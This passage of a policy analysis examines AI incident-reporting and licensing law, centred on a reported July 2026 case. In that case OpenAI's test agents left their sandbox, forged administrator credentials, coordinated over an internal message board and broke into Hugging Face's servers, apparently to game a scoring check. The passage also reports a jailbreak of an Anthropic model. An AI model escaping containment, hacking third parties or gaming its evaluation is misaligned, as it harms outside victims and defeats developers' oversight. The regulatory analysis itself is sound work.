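| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Investigators found the unauthorised administrator, closed some gaps and restarted the tests |
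| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again and found leaked Hugging Face credentials | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Nothing |
| 13–19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own research network | An alert on 19 July started an investigation |
| 20–21 July | | Staff made the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed it the next day |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that around 1,200 agents found the shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it without OpenAI's help and announced it on 16 July.

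OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to four patterns. Agents cheated to raise their scores, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without authorisation and adopted goals from one another. The evidence for the second pattern is striking. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

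(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

Most of the agents already had the answer they needed. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read online that the scoring program also checked whether an agent had used the intended method, and they were looking for a way to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the program did not include the check, so the break-in gained them nothing. One agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized".

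Most of these details come from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people see the episode. The security firm CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's key findings, and the safety groups METR and Redwood Research published a separate investigation of the models' behaviour.

### Did California's law apply?

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. No court appears to have interpreted these definitions, so applying them to the July 2026 case means relying on the statute's text.

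Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control each count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The July incident injured nobody, so it satisfies neither clause, regardless of how much control OpenAI had lost over its agents.

Another clause covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The agents' conduct matches two of the law's descriptions of such a risk, namely a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control. But the law also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Nothing published suggests losses near either threshold.

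The clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls comes closest to covering the July case, in which the agents forged administrator credentials. A person who did that would be deceiving whoever relied on the credentials, though OpenAI could answer that the agents fooled a program rather than the company. The clause's exemption for tests designed to elicit deception would probably not apply, because OpenAI designed this test to elicit hacking. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the text exempts only tests of deception, and the other three clauses have no testing exemption.

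The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". To argue that this one did, a lawyer for the state could quote OpenAI, which calls the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". The company could reply that warning the whole industry is different from admitting that these particular acts made mass casualties more likely. A court could reasonably accept either argument.

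California's emergency services office receives the reports. Its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. His statement was not a formal ruling, and he made it 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report.

The vetoed SB 1047 would probably have covered the incident. Its definition of a safety incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and it did not require an injury. In July Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that by September he was calling the choice of SB 53, the narrower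 law, a mistake.

SB 53 has a second channel for reporting to the state. According to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from the state's emergency services office (Cal OES), large developers must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The state might learn of a July incident this way by October, but only if the company had assessed it as a catastrophic risk and included it in the summary.

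California eventually had to demand the facts. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena, according to *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball). He sued on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI told his office of more than 80 losses of control during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports the response of OpenAI's spokesperson, who said the suit singled the company out for a problem every major laboratory has identified and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. Whoever is right, the state was still asking for basic information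 119 days after OpenAI linked its test to the break-in. A wider reporting duty would have entitled the state to an account of each loss of control within about two weeks of the company discovering it.

### The two federal bills

The FRONTIER Act drops the requirement of injury. The bill text on Rep. Lori Trahan's website lists "Loss of control of such model" as a critical safety incident, and unauthorised access to a model's weights also counts without injury. Like SB 53, the bill exempts testing only in its clause on deception, so a loss of control during a test would be reportable.

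The bill does not define loss of control. The July incident plainly qualifies in the loose sense, since the agents left their environment and attacked another company for days without OpenAI's knowledge. It probably doesn't qualify in the strict sense, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, because OpenAI could stop the test runs once it understood what was happening. The bill lets the Commerce Department set formats and procedures for reports, but does not expressly let it define the term. Each developer would first decide for itself whether an incident counted as loss of control, and the courts would make the final decision.

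The AI Kill Switch Act, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, has a more detailed definition and a much wider exemption. Its covered incidents are:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
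- a loss-of-control scenario, which depends on the system pursuing an unintended goal.

Nobody has reported that the July incident caused deaths or losses on the scale of the second item, or that the agents resisted a shutdown order. It is arguable whether the incident involved concealment. It is also arguable whether it meets the last item, because the agents subverted security controls but did so to pass the test, the goal OpenAI had set them.

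All four items, however, apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". This phrase may exclude the Hugging Face incident, which the bill's sponsors cited in support of the bill. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real conditions and uses adversarial methods. Hugging Face's live servers were not a controlled environment, so the attack on them was not red-teaming. But "other structured testing" must mean testing that lacks at least one of those three features, and the missing one could be the controlled environment. On that reading, anything a model does during a test is exempt, wherever it happens. A judge might well refuse to count a break-in at an unsuspecting company as part of a test, but the drafters have left the question open.

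The surviving print of the bill is dated 13 July, the last day of the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI disclosed it, so the drafters cannot have written the testing exemption with this case in mind. They could still amend the exemption, but to cover the research model that did most of the damage, they would also need to extend the bill to models that a company keeps for itself.

### The European rules

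The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A cyberattack is not on the list. The theft of code and credentials might count as serious harm to property, but the published facts give that reading little support.

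The voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines for the first report, which run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes cyberattacks and a model copying out its own weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules.

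The Code sets a shorter reporting deadline for cyberattacks than for deaths, presumably because an attack may still be spreading. It also asks for updates at least every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

The break-in at Hugging Face fits the Code's second item better than it fits anything in SB 53, but the Code may not cover it, for two reasons. A company could argue that the Code sets deadlines only for incidents that meet the Act's definition, so a cyberattack would count only if it also caused one of the listed harms. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market, and the main model in this case was one of these. The European Commission does not appear to have said publicly how it interprets either point.

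### When the clock starts

For the July incident, the event that starts each deadline matters more than the deadline's length. The table compares two possible starting dates, on the assumption that each rule was in force and covered the incident. The first is 27 June, when staff traced a security alert to the test and learned that agents were using an internal service as a message board and as a route into the network. The second is 20 July, when staff linked the test to Hugging Face.

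| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Due if it started on 27 June | Due if it started on 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Discovering the incident | 15 days | 12 July | 4 August |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred | 72 hours | 30 June | 23 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Becoming aware of the incident | 15 days | 12 July | 4 August |
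| EU Code, cybersecurity breach | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | 5 days | 2 July | 25 July |

If the deadlines ran from 20 July, none of the required reports would have given the authorities new information, because OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. If they ran from 27 June, the FRONTIER Act would have required a report 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, while a 15-day deadline would have expired in the middle of the attack.

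The FRONTIER Act's wording makes the earlier date easier to defend. A company can say that it "discovered" an incident only when its managers understood it. The Act's standard, "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief", is more objective because an official can ask what a sensible person would have concluded from the alert. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but neither provision would have applied here because the agents were stealing data.

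The law must also settle whose knowledge counts as the company's. In late May one OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not appreciate the board's significance. If the team's knowledge counted, a 72-hour deadline running from 26 May would have expired on 29 May, 43 days before the break-in. A statute could settle this by treating the company as knowing whatever its monitoring and security staff know. That would give managers a strong reason to make sure such news reaches them.

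An early report might not have prevented the attack. An official would have had to read it, grasp its importance and persuade OpenAI to stop the test, even though OpenAI's own responders, who had full access to the system, had advised that stopping was unnecessary.

### When the developer does not notice

From 11 to 19 July, no reporting deadline based on the attack itself could have started, because nobody at OpenAI knew of it. Hugging Face knew of the attack but not whose agents were responsible. SB 53 lets victims and other members of the public report critical safety incidents through the same channel as developers. However, the emergency services office must review developers' reports, while it may choose whether to review the public's. A victim would also find it hard to explain why an attack by unknown software qualified as a critical safety incident.

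If every developer had to notify the regulator of its large hacking tests in advance, an official who received a victim's report could call the handful of companies running one that week. Hugging Face said on 16 July that the attack looked like the work of autonomous agents. Such a call might have linked the attack to one of those tests three or four days sooner, and the agents spent those days attacking OpenAI's own network.

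A reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident also gives it some reason not to look for one. OpenAI concluded in its report that the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the July activity as unsafe, but the test ran without them. A legislature could start the clock when a reasonably careful developer would have discovered the incident. Lawyers would argue about that date, so this rule would probably encourage monitoring more than prompt reporting. A separate duty to monitor tests, with coverage that an inspector can measure, would be easier to enforce.

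The other laboratories' silence is hard to interpret for the same reason. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures. The rest may have had none, missed them, or kept them private, and no law then in force ensured that the public would find out which.

### A better definition

OpenAI itself wants a stronger law. It asked California in August to revise SB 53 after the incident, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports. The company said that the framework should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. On incidents, an amendment might read:

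> A developer must report any event in which one of its frontier models, released or not, does any of the following without authorisation: reaches a system, network or account outside the environment assigned to it; obtains or copies model weights; disables or evades a control or monitor; or continues after an instruction to stop. The duty applies even if no one is harmed.

An investigator could apply this using computer logs, without determining goals, intentions or the probability of disaster. It would have covered the agents' unintended internet access in May, the administrator rights they took in June and the break-in in July, but it would not cover a chatbot that flatters its users.

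Lawyers would focus on the phrase "without authorisation", because a developer that authorised everything would never have to report. The statute should therefore count only limits that the developer wrote down before the run began, and should state that no developer can authorise access to someone else's servers.

Testing needs an exemption, because otherwise every successful hacking test would count as an incident. The exemption could cover anything a model does to the systems named in the test plan, if their owners have agreed. An agent would then be exempt while breaking into a practice network, but not once it reached Hugging Face. This exemption would be narrower than the Kill Switch Act's exclusion and, unlike California's, would not depend on what the testers hoped to elicit.

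A list of acts will miss some cases, such as an agent that persuades staff to widen its permissions. Drafters could add any event in which a model's conduct leads the company to open an internal security investigation, which would have included the outage that began on 4 July. But a company might then hesitate to open investigations, so the addition might lose more information than it gained.

### The cost of reporting too much

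The number of reports would depend on which events companies had to report. If each of five companies had 80 losses of control a year and an official spent four hours on each, the work would take 1,600 hours, which is less than a year for one person. But the figure of 80 counts only events that OpenAI acknowledged as losses of control, and the draft clause would also cover an agent that opened one forbidden web page. If the same five companies each ran 100,000 test sessions a day and one in 10,000 crossed a boundary, they would file a total of 50 reports a day, or 18,250 a year. At four hours each, the agency would need about 40 officials just to read them.

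Too many reports can also make the important one easy to miss. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders received the right alert and let the test continue. An official with 50 reports to read that day would probably not have done better.

Two tiers of reporting would reduce the load. A developer could report within 72 hours if a model reached an outsider's system, gained administrator rights, obtained weights or disabled a monitor. It could count lesser events in the quarterly summaries that SB 53 already requires and the FRONTIER Act would require. If one event in a hundred were urgent, the agency would receive about 183 prompt reports a year. The agency could also request the full logs of a random sample of the lesser events to check that companies were not moving serious ones into the lower tier.

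Reporting also burdens developers, since each report takes engineers away from fixing the fault, and an early report will often be wrong. The law can reduce this burden by requiring only a few plain facts at first and allowing corrections later. SB 53 already requires little more than the date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies, and it lets developers amend their reports.

Reports may also describe flaws that other attackers could use, so SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. From January 2027 the emergency services office must publish an anonymised annual summary. The statute lets officials pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention the companies that a model has attacked or might attack. On 26 May, before the July attack, agents in a separate OpenAI training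 run used other people's leaked credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence that the two incidents were connected, but Hugging Face would have had good reason to want to know about the first one in May.

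## Licensing before training or release

Officials learn of an event from incident reports only after it has happened. A licensing law instead forbids an activity until an authority approves it. SB 53 lets a developer publish a thin safety framework and release its model the same day, and the state can only object later. With a licensing law, the developer would have to wait to release the model until an official had read the framework and agreed that it was good enough.

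### What a government could license

A legislature could require a licence for the developer, for each large training run, for each release, or for the building that houses the chips. The licensing authority would have to judge different conditions, using different evidence, for each type of licence.

| Licence for | What the authority would judge | Evidence at that point |
|---|---|---|
| A developer | Oversight: staff, security, monitoring, means of shutdown | Inspections and the company's record with earlier models |
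| A training run | Capability and goals, both as forecasts; oversight of the run itself | Planned compute, reward definitions and containment plans, but no model |
| A release | Capability and goals, by testing; the autonomy the product will allow; oversight after release | The finished model |
| A computing facility | None of the four directly, though a limit on chips is a proxy for capability | Chip counts, power supply and customer records |

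A licence for the developer is the easiest to decide on, because inspectors can test alarms and telephone the person responsible for a shutdown. But a well-run company can still train a dangerous model. A licence for a training run comes early enough to prevent that, but the authority has to decide when it knows least about what the model will be able to do.

An authority has the most evidence about a model at release, but a release licence would not cover internal use. OpenAI would not have needed one for the research model behind most of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. A legislature worried about loss of control would therefore want to require approval before a model's first internal use on real work or in risky tests. Companies would resist this because such first uses are far more frequent than releases.

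### The proposals of 2023

Licensing was among the first ideas that American politicians considered for advanced AI. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and be able to revoke licences. In September the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. A licensed company would have had to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. Most of these requirements concern oversight, so the framework was closer to licensing developers than to approving each model.

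Markus Anderljung and colleagues had made a more detailed case that July, in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They thought regulators would face three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to stop a deployed model from causing harm, and models spread quickly once someone has published or stolen them. They wanted governments to set safety standards and require developers to register and report. A government could enforce these rules by punishing violations afterwards or, more preventively, by requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps to develop one. They also warned that the industry might capture such a regime.

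### A compulsory test without a pass mark

Hawley and Blumenthal returned in September 2025 with a bill that stops short of full licensing. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, to hand over a model's code, training data and weights. A developer that did not comply could not deploy the model, including by publishing its weights. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different trigger, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by resolution.

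The programme would collect data on how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". These incidents include scheming, threats to critical infrastructure and loss of control, which the bill defines by seven kinds of behaviour:

- acting contrary to instructions or programming;
- deviating from established rules;
- altering rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
- operating beyond the intended scope;
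- pursuing goals that its designers or operators did not intend;
- subverting oversight or shutdown;
- otherwise behaving unpredictably in a way that harms humanity.

Testers could observe an attempt to subvert a shutdown, but the first item is so broad that, read literally, it puts the likelihood of loss of control close to 100 per cent for every model. That figure would not distinguish dangerous models from error-prone ones. The department would probably have to report a separate result for each kind of behaviour.

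More importantly, the bill sets no pass mark for the tests. A developer only has to take part, so it could sell a model that had disabled its shutdown mechanism in half of its trials. The department would report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them, but could not refuse permission. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing a test, and does not specify whether a developer is in compliance while the test is running. If taking part is enough to comply, a company could sign up and release the model the same day; if the test has to be finished first, the department could hold up a model for a year without ever finding it unsafe.

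The deployment ban does not apply to internal use, but the duty to take part covers developers that are only preparing a training run. The department could therefore at least ask to examine a model that a company keeps for itself.

The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day. In *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Biometric Update predicts that this would hurt even the largest companies. That seems doubtful, since Anthropic was spending nearly $110 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A court could, however, set a higher fine. Biometric Update also cites Daniel Ho of Stanford, who considers testing before deployment important but insufficient and wants adverse-event reporting as well.

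The bill would mainly produce advice. Within 360 days the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on certification and licensing. The programme would also have to propose ways to manage the development of superintelligence, which could include nationalisation. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. *Review* (2025), from Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows security legislation, calls the scheme de facto regulation that would certainly grow into actual regulation. "Certainly" is too strong, but a department that already held the weights and test results of every large model would need only the power to refuse permission to turn the scheme into licensing.

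In mid-September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Hawley said the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). No vote appears to have followed, and the bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends.

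### A power to block

Other proposals let a developer release a model unless the government objects. Senate negotiators were discussing such a bill in September 2026, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions.

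A duty of care is a standard rather than a rule. Courts apply it to doctors by asking what a competent doctor would have done, and they can call other doctors as witnesses. For loss of control, courts would have much less established practice to compare with, and most potential witnesses work for the few companies the law would cover.

It is also unclear whether the Senate bill would cover loss of control. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said the bill was about biological or nuclear threats. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted national laboratories to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. Testing whether a model can help a terrorist does not show whether it would evade its developer's control.

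*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) noted that the negotiators had published no text and disagreed about who should run the tests. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said that any committee action would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October Cantwell presented her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. No agreed bill appears to have emerged by early December.

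Anthropic's draft bill, which *Politico* obtained in October, places more of the burden on the government. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each company and its models. An evaluator who finds a sufficiently grave risk must report it to the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The department must then take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who decides whether to stop the release. No other federal agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

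Under the draft, a risk is grave enough if the model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people (TechSpot also gives this figure as "50 or more") or cause at least $1 billion in damage. The risk must arise from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Because it names the last of these, the draft covers loss of control more clearly than the Senate talks did.

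TechSpot jokes that 49 deaths and $999 million of damage would apparently be acceptable. Any numerical threshold has that problem, and the word "could" causes more trouble. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected loss is

0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million,

which is half the threshold, yet the model plainly could cause far more than $1 billion. If any chance at all is enough, the government could block almost every capable model. If the harm must be likely, it could block hardly any before the harm occurred. A judge would need the statute to name a probability, and the testers would then have to estimate one.

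The periodic assessments might also come too late, because a developer could release a model before an evaluator had finished. Anthropic has an interest in a demanding procedure, because two of its models were taken off the market by letter in June. The company says the draft reflects proposals it has promoted since then. No member of Congress appears to have introduced the draft.

### Prohibiting superintelligence

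A prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, amounts to a licensing rule under which nobody can yet qualify. In October 2025, a public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support. A treaty with those terms would have to specify who decides whether a consensus exists. According to TechSpot, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed an American ban with prison sentences of up to 20 years.

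The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act shows how hard it is to define what is banned. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can operate autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and has the potential to modify itself in ways that could "plausibly circumvent human control". AI that someone could easily modify to have all three characteristics also counts. This definition is adequate for the bill's purpose of telling the department what to study. It would be a poor basis for a prison sentence, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

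Treaty drafters usually propose banning training runs above a certain size instead, though no such treaty is in force. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that would forbid training with more than 10^24 operations. A model with 37 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes more than three times that amount, so the ban would rule out many new models that nobody would call superintelligent. Its supporters accept this because they do not expect anyone to recognise the dangerous model in time. A limit of 10^27, at the other end of the proposed range, would rule out far fewer such models but allow ten times as much training as the threshold American laws use to define a frontier model.

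### The export controls of June 2026

In June 2026 the federal government imposed a licence requirement on two AI models, although no statute licenses such models. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an executive order of 2 June had invited developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release and had expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, which had just released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. The company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

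#### The legal basis

The letter cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, lets the department require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia, though the letter covered every foreign person worldwide.

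Both provisions concern exports, and letting a person type a question into Fable 5 is probably not an export. The model stays on the provider's computers, and the user receives only an answer. Mayer Brown points out that the department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

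The government could argue that access gives away the technology gradually, because a foreign laboratory that collects enough of a model's answers can train its own model on them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the regulations exclude compiled programs from the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover their source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal framework "facially plausible". He notes that the regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon. But that would justify a ban on all access only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers.

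A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, which left unsettled what counts as an export.

#### What the government judged

The government was worried about people misusing the models rather than about the models escaping. Researchers, reportedly at Amazon, had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and write code showing how to exploit them. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for the export controls.

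Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. Spencer Fane reports that Anthropic reproduced the results with weaker models, including GPT-5.5, and that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. If Anthropic and the executives were right, withdrawing these two models removed very little risk, because anyone could get the same help from other models.

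Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's AI testing office, did that work. Other departments had not formally reviewed the letter, and Kessler said the law did not require them to. Of the four conditions, the government had considered capability and perhaps the company's oversight of its users. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that it examined the models' goals or how much freedom customers gave them.

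#### How the controls ended

On 26 June the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. A filter that missed 1 per cent would still let an attacker through at least once in 100 independent attempts with a probability of

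1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63,

so much depends on whether the company notices and suspends someone who keeps trying.

The department reserved the right to bring the controls back but set out no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reasonably questions how voluntary the review of new models is.

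The episode shows that a government can take a hosted model offline within hours. A licensing statute would add a published standard and a right of appeal. Anthropic could have checked its filter against the standard before release, and a judge could have heard the dispute over the minor flaws. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argues that unless the government considers broader safety rules, private orders of this kind may be its only option.

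### What aircraft and drug makers have to show

Aviation authorities approve an aircraft's design, the factory that builds it and each finished aircraft. For a large airliner, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean about one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody could demonstrate this by flying, because n hours without a failure only put the rate below about 3/n per hour. Reaching one in a billion would take three billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years for one aircraft.

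Manufacturers therefore calculate the risk from the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft is lost only when both fail in the same hour, the probability in any given hour is

10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10,

which meets the standard. An AI developer could make this sort of calculation for some of the equipment around a model, such as network barriers and power switches. It could not do so for the model, because nobody knows the failure rates of the components inside it. The safeguards may not fail independently either, since a model that can deceive one monitor has a better chance of deceiving the next.

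Medicines are a closer match, because a regulator can approve a drug without knowing exactly how it works. In the United States, a company first sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its plan for testing the drug on people, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. The company then tests the drug on progressively larger groups and applies for approval with evidence from controlled trials. An AI developer could similarly test a model in a sealed environment, then release it to a few hundred selected customers, and then to the public. The release to trusted partners in June 2026 was a hurried version of the middle stage.

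A drug trial in which 3,000 patients suffer no serious reaction shows only that the rate of such reactions is probably below one in 1,000. Regulators accept that uncertainty because they can withdraw the drug and rarer reactions harm people one at a time, whereas a single loss of control of AI might be impossible to reverse. Unlike a drug, a model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Models may also change from month to month after approval, which a pill does not, so a licensing law for AI would have to specify which updates need a new approval.

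With current methods, a developer could give a licensing authority good evidence about its security, monitoring and shutdown arrangements, fair evidence about what a model can do, and weak evidence about what the model is inclined to do. This evidence supports licensing developers much better than it supports certifying that a particular model is safe.

### Objections and replies

#### Too few experts

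Lorica expects that government agencies will struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier systems. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make the shortage worse because it provides no new money. An authority without enough experts tends to rely on the company it regulates. For example, the US aviation regulator delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's employees, and two crashes of the plane in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

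The number of frontier models is small enough for now that a licensing authority could staff their review. If 30 models a year needed review and each occupied ten specialists for two months, the authority would need 50 reviewers. Developers could pay for them through fees, as drug companies do at the FDA, and the Department of Energy's laboratories already employ experts in computing and weapons. At 200 models a year, the authority would need more than 330 reviewers, so it would have to raise its threshold for review or examine most applications less thoroughly.

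#### Protection for the largest companies

A licence that costs $10 million to obtain adds 1 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 20 per cent to the cost of a $50 million run. Large companies can also send more lawyers and engineers to the meetings where officials write the standards. Suspicion is reasonable when a leading developer drafts the bill, as Anthropic did.

A high threshold partly addresses this objection because it exempts small companies, but it also exempts any small company that builds something dangerous. Without a statute, companies may still be treated unequally. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to apply the June controls to other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities.

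#### Delay

Licensing officials can expect more blame for approving a harmful product than for delaying a useful one, which gives them a reason to be slow. The FDA aims to complete an ordinary drug review in about ten months. If METR's estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time holds, the time horizon of the best models would grow nearly sevenfold during a review of that length, and the public would be using models far behind those inside the laboratories. Roll Call reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson opposes a moratorium on AI development because the United States would "lose our edge to China".

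A 30-day review, the period in the June executive order, would be much less of a burden, because the time horizon grows by only about a fifth in that time. The statute could treat a model as approved if the authority missed the deadline, but an overloaded authority would then approve models without reading their applications. For the few models with the most worrying test results, a missed deadline should therefore probably mean refusal.

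#### Foreign and open-weight models

An American licence does not stop a laboratory abroad from training a model and publishing its weights. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. That argument holds for published weights, but the developer's servers are a chokepoint for a hosted model, as the events of 12 June showed.

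A licensing requirement could still keep unapproved foreign models off large American cloud services, and licensing computing facilities would help enforce this. The requirement could also stop domestic developers from publishing a model's weights before anyone had tested them. These measures would reduce the number of powerful machines running unapproved models, but only an agreement with other governments could stop foreign developers from building them.

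#### Free speech

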